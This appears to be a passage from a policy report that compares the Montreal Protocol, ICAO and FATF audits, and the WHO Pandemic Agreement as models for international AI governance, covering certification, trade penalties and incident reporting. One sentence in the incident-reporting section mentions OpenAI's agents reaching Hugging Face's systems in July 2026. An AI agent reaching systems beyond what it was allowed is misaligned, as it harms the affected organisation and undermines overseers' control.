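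### Keeping expert advice separate from bargaining

Three panels advise the parties on atmospheric science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics. Governments nominate many of the experts, but the members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. The technology panel has committees for particular uses, such as foam, refrigeration and fire protection. In July 2026, for example, governments discussed whether aircraft still need halons, with technical advice from the panel and its committees (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Many of the committees' members work for companies that use or sell the chemicals or their replacements. They therefore have up-to-date knowledge, and sometimes a financial interest that they have to declare.

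The panels set out the facts and the options, and the parties decide, as they did with the Fund's budget for 2027–2029. Governments considered the technology panel's first estimate in July 2026 and gave it further instructions for a second report, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. allAfrica gives the panel's estimate as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed in November on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The total is 57% of the panel's lower figure. The previous budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

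So the panel's independence did not secure the money it thought necessary, but it did prevent governments from presenting what they were willing to pay as an expert estimate of need. The low figure also partly reflects slow spending, which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had criticised the year before.

### The secret CFC-11 factories

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

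Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, to make insulating foam. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019, global emissions had returned to about their average for 2008–2012, as Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021.

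Scientists took more than five years to discover and publish the problem, but emissions fell within about a year of the first report. The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because it relies on governments to report production, and a government may not know about an illegal factory. The Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its existing CFC plants, but the payment could not stop anyone from building new ones. The episode is also some evidence of the treaty's depth, since the ban had evidently been preventing production that would have been profitable.

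The stations that detected the CFC-11 emissions belonged to research networks, and eight years after that discovery the Protocol still depends heavily on monitoring that it does not control. Many regions, particularly in the Global South, have too few stations for scientists to trace a new source. The parties set aside $400,000 in 2025 to evaluate possible sites, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the committee decided in July 2026 to support pilot projects. But in November the parties failed to agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. At the same meeting they discussed the gap between the amount of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, that governments report emitting and the amount that scientists observe. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries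 to share data voluntarily.

### How much of this would work for AI

In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) names the Montreal Protocol as one of the models for a proposed AI body. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make it. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. In both cases, a treaty among only a few governments could cover most production. However, making CFCs required a chemical plant, while a thief who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

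DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. AI developers have no such replacement to sell, and a company that delays a model for testing loses time to its rivals. The nearest equivalent would be a safer way to build equally capable models. If researchers found one that cost little more, an AI treaty would be much easier to negotiate.

Detection would be harder for AI as well. Air carries CFC-11 from a secret factory to monitoring stations thousands of kilometres away, whatever the factory's owner or government reports, whereas software leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors could compare sales of AI chips with the computing capacity that governments declare, much as Montzka and colleagues compared emissions with reported production. But chip smuggling is widespread, so many chips would be missing from the sales records. A five-year delay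 would also be far more serious, because a dangerous model would be obsolete by the time anyone found it.

A trade ban could be powerful if the states that control advanced chips joined and refused to supply outsiders. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, because the ban would hurt members more. The exemption for non-parties that meet the rules would be useful because Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, is not a member of the UN.

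The double majority might transfer better than the rest of the treaty, provided that the founders chose different groups. A vote weighted by computing capacity, like the Protocol's original rule, would let the United States block any decision alone, because it has well over half of the total. If the United States and China formed one group and all other states the other, each of the two countries would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. This is a serious drawback, but both countries would probably demand a veto anyway, and the other states would at least gain one as a group. The body could then tighten existing rules without new ratifications, for example by lowering the computing power threshold above which a developer must submit a model for testing. It would need a faster procedure than the Protocol's, though, which requires six months' notice and another six months before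 a change takes effect. At its recent rate of growth, AI computing capacity would more than triple in that year.

The Multilateral Fund is the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy for AI. It paid countries to give up a dangerous product, whereas most proposed AI funds would help countries acquire one. Each factory the Fund converted reduced the danger, and the need for money should eventually end. An AI fund that buys computing capacity may increase the danger with each project, and its recipients will want newer equipment every few years.

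A fund modelled more closely on the Montreal Protocol's would pay only the incremental cost of safety. For instance, if a country planned a $100 million data centre, and secure facilities and usage records raised the price to $108 million, the fund would pay the extra $8 million. Unlike a general computing subsidy, this would reward a country for accepting oversight. But it would help only countries that can afford the first $100 million, and many of the governments that ranked capacity building highest cannot.

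## Audits of governments in aviation and in money laundering control

The Montreal Protocol leaves each government to police its own factories. Two international organisations check how well governments regulate their own industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has 193 member states, nearly every state in the world. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, has about 40 members. ICAO audits the government regulators that inspect airlines, and FATF audits those that inspect banks, rather than inspecting the companies themselves. Other countries can restrict their dealings with a country that fails an audit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI.

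### How an aviation standard takes effect

Delegates from 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in about a month in late 1944. Article 44 requires ICAO both to promote the safety of flight and to foster the development of international air transport, giving every member a fair opportunity to operate international airlines. The US aviation regulator had a similar double duty, which Congress weakened in 1996. The conflict between safety and development is milder at ICAO because it does not license airlines or aircraft, so it never has to weigh one company's growth against a safety rule. Members' dues also go mainly to standards and audits, while governments that want technical assistance projects pay for most of them.

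A Council of 36 states adopts the standards. The Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, elects the Council every three years. It chooses 11 states of chief importance in air transport, 12 others that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and 13 more so that every region is represented. Leading states have less protection than the IAEA's reserved seats give them, because they can lose the election. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and failed to regain it in 2025. The United States and China would probably want a firmer guarantee of a seat before they joined an AI body.

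A new standard usually begins as a proposal from a government, an industry group or ICAO's own staff. A panel of specialists drafts the text. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts who serve in a personal capacity, reviews the draft and sends it to all members for comment, normally for three months. The Council can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority. This process takes about two years on average. Members usually have about four months to object, and a majority can block the standard. Otherwise, it normally applies about four months later. No parliament has to ratify it, but a government that cannot or will not follow it may notify ICAO of the difference.

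Some standards take far longer. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the Council adopted a standard that requires airlines to track large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes, and it applied from November 2018. In March 2016 the Council decided that new large aircraft must automatically send their position every minute when in distress. ICAO planned to apply this rule from 2021 but postponed it until January 2025, almost eleven years after the disappearance.

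Much of that delay came from designing and installing equipment, which AI developers could often avoid. But even the usual two years would be too long for some AI rules. If computing costs fall at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a threshold based on the cost of a given level of performance would be ten times too high by the time the Council adopted it.

### What ICAO's audits find

ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999, after a rise in accidents over the previous two decades. The auditors use a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They ask, for example, whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft and records, and whether the regulator has enough qualified staff. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

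According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average score for 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Scores differ widely by region and subject. The table compares scores for adequate aviation laws with scores for resolving safety problems that the authorities have identified.

| Region | Aviation law, 2024 | Resolving problems, 2014 | Resolving problems, 2024 |
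|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 28.5% | 35.7% |
| South America | 78.3% | 65.1% | 63.9% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Western and Central African states have aviation laws almost as good as Europe's by this measure, but their score for resolving known problems is only half as high. A parliament can pass a good law quickly, but fixing a problem takes inspectors, money and sometimes a willingness to ground a state-owned airline. An AI body that certified countries based on their laws would therefore certify many that cannot enforce them.

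When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before, the score had risen in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fallen in 39, by 15 points on average. A good result can therefore go out of date, and audits are infrequent. ICAO carried out about 40 in the three years to 2024. At that rate, it would need 14 or 15 years to audit every member once. It had never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen.

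Governments can also postpone an audit. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven postponements in 2025, against 20 audits and other checks that went ahead. Auditors identified 2,862 faults that year and closed 985, counting both new faults and those found earlier. ICAO has not decided whether to set an age limit for audit results. It relies heavily on auditors lent by governments, and had recently trained more than 110 of them in new questions about safety management. An AI body could borrow staff in the same way, but few governments have suitable people to spare.

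Flying has become much safer since the audits began, with fewer fatal accidents despite more traffic. ICAO attributes this partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures. It compares actual accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. That projection implausibly assumes that aircraft and pilot training would not have improved after 1999 without the audits. The audits probably helped, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

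### Help for weak regulators and penalties from large markets

A government that fails an audit can get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan revealed a serious problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Small countries can also pool their inspectors in regional organisations, as the members of the East African Community do. Being small need not prevent a country from doing well. Fiji scored 76.25%, well above the global average, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026).

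LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria raised its score from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a follow-up mission in April 2026. Such missions check whether a government has corrected the faults found in an earlier audit. Government officials know the questions beforehand, so they can concentrate on what the auditors will check. The corrections may still be worthwhile, but the rise of 21 points probably overstates the gain in safety.

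ICAO itself cannot ground an airline, so the penalty comes from large markets. The FAA, the American regulator, judges whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards and can keep out airlines from countries whose regulators do not. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing American flights but not add new ones. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and often bans every airline from a country whose regulator it distrusts. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018. Trager and colleagues note that China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

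These governments use ICAO's standards but make their own decisions. The EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years after ICAO declared the serious problem there resolved. Satisfying ICAO may therefore not be enough for a poor country to regain access to the market it cares about.

Audits are less useful against failures in a leading state. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is one of the world's most experienced regulators, and other countries relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later criticised the FAA for leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing. ICAO's auditors check a regulator's rules, staff and procedures, so they were very unlikely to find a flaw in one aircraft's software.

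However, other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. China acted the day after the second crash, and the EU a day later. This is good evidence that large markets will sometimes shut out a leading state's product, though China and the EU did so only after two crashes and for a single aircraft type.

### The FATF and its grey list

The FATF has no founding treaty. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries created it in 1989. China, India, Brazil and South Africa have since joined. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, which apply the FATF's rules and evaluate their own members. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. The regional bodies can take part in FATF meetings, but the 40 or so full members set the rules and decide who has broken them.

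The FATF calls its audits mutual evaluations. Financial supervisors, lawyers and police officers from other governments compare a country's laws with the FATF's recommendations. They then visit for about two weeks to judge 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money. FATF members discuss the draft report and adopt it by consensus. An AI body might prefer the rule used under the OECD's convention against bribery. The convention's members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", according to a former OECD chief of staff writing in IPS Journal, so the country under review cannot block a report alone.

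A country that does badly normally has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the grey list. The country then agrees to a plan with deadlines, and the FATF monitors its progress. A separate blacklist covers countries that do not cooperate, such as North Korea. In June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

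Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction, but foreign banks have to spend more on checking customers in a listed country, and some leave instead. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the effect using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Many other things affect capital flows, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, so they used a statistical method that picks out the relevant influences from a long list. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country was listed, or about $1.9 billion in a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. Inflows recovered soon after the first fall.

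Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They tried to exclude the effect of what banks had already done in anticipation of the formal listing, so a lower figure is not surprising. They also found that inflows regained only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list. Several older studies found little or no effect. Countries are put on the list because their institutions are weak, which may itself discourage investors, and no statistical method can fully separate that effect from the effect of listing. Grey-listing probably reduces inflows, but the 7.6% estimate looks high.

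Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing countries, which also complain that the FATF lists them most often. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list, although the FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to identify who really owns companies. The old criteria were based mostly on the number of failures and gave little weight to how much criminal money passed through a country, so a poor state with few specialists could easily qualify for the list without being important to money launderers.

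In October 2024 the FATF changed the criteria to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It will generally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. The change applies to a round of evaluations that began only recently, so its effect is still unclear. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, explains that Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa were removed from the list in October 2025 after correcting faults under their existing plans. Their removal is therefore not evidence that the change works.

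Politics also affects the list. In 2021 India's foreign minister said publicly that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on it. Governments would be even more tempted to influence an AI body whose decisions could cut a country off from chips.

The FATF has clearly improved governments' formal compliance with its recommendations. By its own count, which Trager and colleagues cite, 76% of countries complied satisfactorily in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It has had much less effect on crime. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the system deprives criminals of less than 0.1% of their income, though this estimate is rough and cannot count the criminals whom the rules deter. Critics also argue that the list pushes developing countries into superficial compliance, in which they pass the laws evaluators look for and bear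 the costs.

ICAO gives nearly every state a vote on its rules, and the FATF does not. ICAO's wide membership made its standards more legitimate, but both bodies depend on rich countries' markets for enforcement.

### The proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies and cover only civilian AI. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards in law and could enforce them. In their example, a certified country would license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not supply computing power to an unlicensed developer.

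Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. The proposal would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, to stop governments from leaving others to punish violators. Every member would then have the restrictions in domestic law, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change the rules. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement could unravel if a large market left.

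The plan also deals with the fear that inspectors would steal secrets. National regulators would examine their own country's developers, and the international staff would examine the regulators. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. This would work much like development aid, but without spreading dangerous technology.

Secrecy would still make some standards hard to justify. If an American company discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the licensing threshold ought to fall, but the US government could not explain why without revealing the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a recommended standard without seeing the technical reasons for it. They accept that this would be less persuasive. A Chinese delegate would have good reason to suspect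 a commercial motive.

They suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states and balancing these with seats for others. They also recommend that a smaller group consider starting first, partly because this might put pressure on the rest to agree. The FATF began this way and grew, but countries that joined its system late had to accept rules they had not written.

### What AI lacks

ICAO's rules draw on decades of accident investigations, and auditors can check some of them by physical measurement, such as measuring a runway. AI has no comparable body of agreed technical standards. Trager and colleagues' proposal is conditional on enough international consensus about minimum standards, and specialists still disagree about which test results would show that a frontier model is safe. The FATF is a more hopeful precedent because many of its rules concern conduct, such as checking who a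 customer is and reporting suspicious payments. An AI body could similarly begin by requiring countries to make developers report incidents, protect their models from theft and admit outside testers, all of which auditors could check now. However, the FATF's record suggests that governments can adopt such procedures without greatly reducing the danger they are meant to address.

The proposal also assumes that the leading AI states will have competent regulators. In October 2026, the former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that only a few countries have an AI ministry and that none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies. The United States has no federal agency that licenses frontier models. China's internet regulator reviews many AI services before their release, but much of that review concerns political content. ICAO's scores suggest that building regulators around the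 world would take decades. But an AI body would not need all of them at once, because few countries have frontier developers. It could audit five or six regulators every year, while ICAO cannot audit all 193 of its member states that often.

Those audits would often miss military AI, which is a large gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national AI rules often exempt defence, as the EU's AI Act does. A developer could supply nearly the same model to an army and to the public, and auditors would examine only the civilian version.

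The penalty is the hardest part of these audit systems to apply to AI. The United States lost little when it stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights, but a European government that banned uncertified American AI would hurt thousands of its own companies. It would also struggle to tell which imports relied on the banned systems, since customs officers cannot detect whether an AI model was used in making a car or a medicine.

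There is less trade left to threaten between the United States and China. The US government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China because of military rivalry, and American chatbots are not officially available there. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. China could meet every standard and still be unable to buy them, so it would have little reason to submit to audits to get them.

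The threat would be much stronger against countries that import their chips and want to host data centres. Certification could therefore stop developers from moving to places with lax rules, which would be valuable if the United States and China had strict rules. To make those two countries accept such rules, other governments would have to be willing to do without American and Chinese AI, as they did without the 737 MAX for more than a year.

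## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the trade of pathogen samples for vaccines

Countries cooperate with ICAO and the FATF largely because they fear losing business. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency to which nearly every state belongs, is trying to set up a system that relies on rewards instead. Countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered access to technology in exchange for safety commitments, but here developing countries often hold the samples and sequences that rich countries need.

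### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent flu samples to a network that the WHO coordinates. The network's specialists study how the viruses are changing and prepare strains for vaccines. They used to pass these strains to manufacturers without asking for anything in return.

By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and the Indonesian government stopped sending samples. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without permission, and that Indonesia would probably not get enough vaccine in a pandemic. Both complaints had merit, since laboratories were supposed to ask the country of origin before passing samples on under the WHO's own guidelines, and rich countries had already signed contracts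 for much of any future supply.

Indonesia sent only a few samples over the following year, and governments took four years to agree on a response. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011, a vaccine or drug company that wants samples from the laboratory network signs a contract with the WHO. The company chooses at least two commitments from a list of six, such as donating about 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving a similar share at affordable prices. Companies also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the network's annual running cost when governments agreed on the framework.

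The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its contracts have not been tested in one because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. It also deals mainly with physical samples, which companies need less and less. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020 within two days of the virus's sequence appearing online.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its Article 12, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system for pathogen samples and their genetic sequences. Countries are to share both quickly and receive a fair share of the benefits, with the two aims "on an equal footing". All parts of the system must start at the same time, so companies cannot use it to get samples while the vaccine contracts are still under negotiation.

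In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the company's size and type. The WHO then distributes the products according to health risk and need. If the participating companies made a billion doses of vaccine a month, the WHO would get 100 million free and could buy up to another 100 million.

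Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, 20% of which is 2.2 billion. By mid-January 2022, Covax, the programme that supplied vaccines mainly to poorer countries, had delivered only one billion doses, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The 20% would also arrive as factories produced it, whereas Covax often had to wait behind richer buyers.

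The agreement does not define a participating manufacturer. If companies with 60% of world production signed contracts, the WHO's share would be 12% of the world's supply, and only half of that would have to be free. A contract also binds the company but not the government of the country where its factory is. In March 2021, during a surge of Covid-19 at home, India held back exports from the Serum Institute, Covax's main supplier. Article 12 calls for a system that makes exports easier, but it doesn't forbid governments from holding them back.

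The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, which means an outbreak that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so. For lesser international emergencies, Article 12 requires contracts but mentions only "options" for access to products. It also refers to "options" for licences that would let manufacturers in developing countries make the products.

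### Why the annex is late

Governments settled the production share in the 2025 talks. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes a final session of more than 24 hours, in which the last dispute was whether the transfer of technology to other manufacturers should be strictly voluntary. Governments left the detailed rules for PABS to an annex because they could not otherwise have finished the rest of the agreement in time. The resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025) gave a working group until May 2026 to deliver the annex. No state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopts the annex, so provisions on disease surveillance and laboratory safety must also wait. The resolution urges states to act voluntarily if a pandemic comes first.

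The working group missed its deadline. According to Malay Mail's *Pandemic treaty talks deadlocked, leaving world ‘largely unprepared’, WHO warned* (2026), governments disagreed over access to sequences, how much companies should pay, and whether developing countries should have guaranteed access to vaccines outside pandemics. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the separate models that the Africa Group and the European Union put forward in July 2026. Both would use a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, approved databases, binding contracts and a permanent identifier that links each sample to its sequences. The table shows where they differ.

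| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | In the countries or regions that supply them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| How users get sequences | By accepting a data access agreement | By several routes with different conditions |
| When companies accept duties | Before they get access | Depends on the user, the purpose and any commercial use |

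The Africa Group has the support of the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing and emerging countries that include China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly from these two groups, submitted draft standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the full set of duties on early research would slow that research, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system.

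The EU has a point about early research, since a student who downloads a sequence for a thesis will probably never have a vaccine to share. But a contract signed when users get access could impose production duties only once a product is on sale, which would burden the student very little. Registration alone does not seem to deter many scientists. GISAID, a database founded in 2008 partly in response to the bird flu dispute, requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions, but laboratories have sent it millions of Covid-19 sequences.

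Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, suggested a different compromise at the Assembly in May 2026. Governments would enforce benefit-sharing themselves, and a company's duty would begin when it files a patent or registers or sells a product, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The duty would not apply to early research. But *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' demands, reports that the Africa Group objected to delaying contracts until patents protect the products. By then, countries would already have handed over the samples and have little left to bargain with.

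All the member states supported more time for the talks. On 19 May the Assembly extended them to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026, as WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records. In the debate, however, Pakistan accused some governments of trying to "hollow out Article 12", and Namibia complained that the annex might use "shall" for access and "options" for benefits. Namibia's criticism applies partly to the 2025 agreement, which already uses "options" for access to products in lesser emergencies and for manufacturing licences. The EU warned that companies would stay away from a system that discouraged research.

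Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO*, also written for the Third World Network, that developing countries did win one change to the working group's instructions, which now include developing "legally binding contracts". Japan, Switzerland and the EU had tried to keep this out. The contents of the contracts are still undecided. Colombia has suggested voting on contentious points. Developing countries could probably win such votes, but governments with large drug industries might then refuse to ratify.

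The working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The group's chairs reported progress on access and benefits, and governments plan three more rounds of talks between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Once the Assembly adopts the annex, 60 states must still ratify the agreement. Helen Clark, a former New Zealand prime minister who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May 2026 that this could take two to three years, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). On that estimate, the agreement would take effect in 2028 or 2029, eight or nine years after the start of the pandemic that prompted it.

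### The withdrawal of the United States

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement while the withdrawal was pending. The US government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on reporting outbreaks.

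This weakens the exchange because American companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, made a large share of the Covid-19 vaccines that rich countries used. Depending on how the annex defines participation, an American company might still sign a contract with the WHO, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country. The WHO has also lost its largest donor.

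The United States supplies pathogen samples as well as vaccines. H5N1 appeared in American dairy cattle in 2024, and about 70 people there had caught the virus by early 2025. Other countries needed samples of the virus for their own research, just as rich countries had needed Indonesia's in 2007.

Ramakrishnan reports that after the United States withdrew, several people, including negotiators from developed countries, urged developing countries to compromise to show that international cooperation could work without it. Developing countries replied that a treaty is worth having only if it changes rights and duties. The withdrawal may have strengthened their position somewhat if the remaining rich countries badly want a success.

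### Should sharing depend on benefits?

A country that reports an outbreak suffers most of the harm from doing so, while other countries get much of the benefit. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments banned travel from southern Africa. The argument for linking sample sharing to vaccine access is that countries will have little reason to report outbreaks if others respond this way. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's representative making a similar point in a November 2026 speech: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

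Countries that share samples first also have little power to negotiate afterwards. In April 2009 laboratories in North America quickly shared the new H1N1 flu virus, but rich countries secured most of the early vaccine through advance contracts. The WHO delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

Yet these cases also suggest that countries have some reason to report outbreaks even without benefits. Mexico in 2009 and South Africa in 2021 both shared what they knew without any guarantee of vaccines. Governments want help for their own patients, and other countries tend to find out about a large outbreak anyway. The International Health Regulations also require a government to notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But political secrecy delayed sharing in January 2020, when several Chinese laboratories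 had sequenced the new coronavirus before one team published the sequence on 11 January without official permission. A promise of vaccines would probably have done little to change that secrecy.

The argument against tying samples to vaccines is that a dispute over benefits can delay surveillance that every country needs, including the countries making the demands. In 2007 scientists received few new virus samples from the country where H5N1 was killing the most people. The delay did little harm because that strain did not start a pandemic, but nobody could have known this at the time. The 2011 framework did not guarantee sharing. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from American laboratories for more than a year.

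The Pandemic Agreement is now the best evidence against linking the supply of pathogen samples to access to vaccines. Eighteen months after its adoption, none of it is in force, including provisions that have little to do with vaccines. But developing countries' insistence on the link also produced the only binding contracts that give the WHO a share of pandemic flu vaccine, and it secured a 20% target, which appeals to generosity had never done. The link seems reasonable for samples and sequences, where companies profit from what countries supply, but it was a mistake to delay the whole agreement for it.

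The initial alert should not depend on benefits. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must already report an outbreak whether or not they receive vaccines. This separation is imperfect, since a vaccine maker can do little with an alert until it has the pathogen's sequence, but other governments can at least start testing travellers and preparing hospitals.

### Who holds the information about AI incidents

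Companies in rich countries and China hold most frontier AI models and most of the evidence about incidents involving them. After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, those two companies held the records that investigators needed. If Ghana refused to report AI incidents until it received computing access, American developers would lose little, because they could find most of the same information in their own logs. A developing country therefore cannot expect withholding incident reports to give it the leverage that Indonesia gained in 2007 by withholding bird flu samples.

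There are exceptions, and they may grow. A developer cannot see what happens when people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers. It may also miss harm that appears only outside its systems, such as a fraud in a local language or a wrong diagnosis in a rural clinic. Reports of such incidents from developing countries would be valuable to everyone. They would probably justify funding the staff who collect them, but I doubt a country could exchange them for a data centre.

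The main task is to get developers to report despite risks such as lawsuits, regulatory action and embarrassment. Offering vaccines or computing power would not reduce any of these risks. Aviation is a more relevant precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A similar promise to AI developers would encourage reports of near misses, but it could also shield a careless company. A legal duty to report would be safer for serious incidents, and only the developers' home governments, chiefly the United States and China, can readily enforce one.

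Sharing the benefits of incident reports should be easier than sharing vaccines. Early in a pandemic, every dose that goes to the WHO is one that another buyer cannot have, so governments argue over what percentage it should get. A warning or a software fix can go to every member at almost no extra cost, and sending it does not spread dangerous capabilities, as sharing a powerful model might. Developers would still want to withhold some details that attackers could use until they had repaired the flaw. Governments that want their own AI industry would also consider warnings a poor substitute for computing power.

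Founders of an AI body could still link incident reporting to larger benefits, but copying the Pandemic Agreement's timetable would be unwise. Its rule that nothing starts until everything is ready protects countries from giving away samples without getting anything in return. In an AI treaty, the same rule would mostly delay reports from American and Chinese developers. The founders could instead start the reporting duty at once and let it lapse after, say, three years if members have not agreed on benefits. That deadline would put pressure on the leading AI states only if they had come to value the other members' reports.

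## Scientific assessment by the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI

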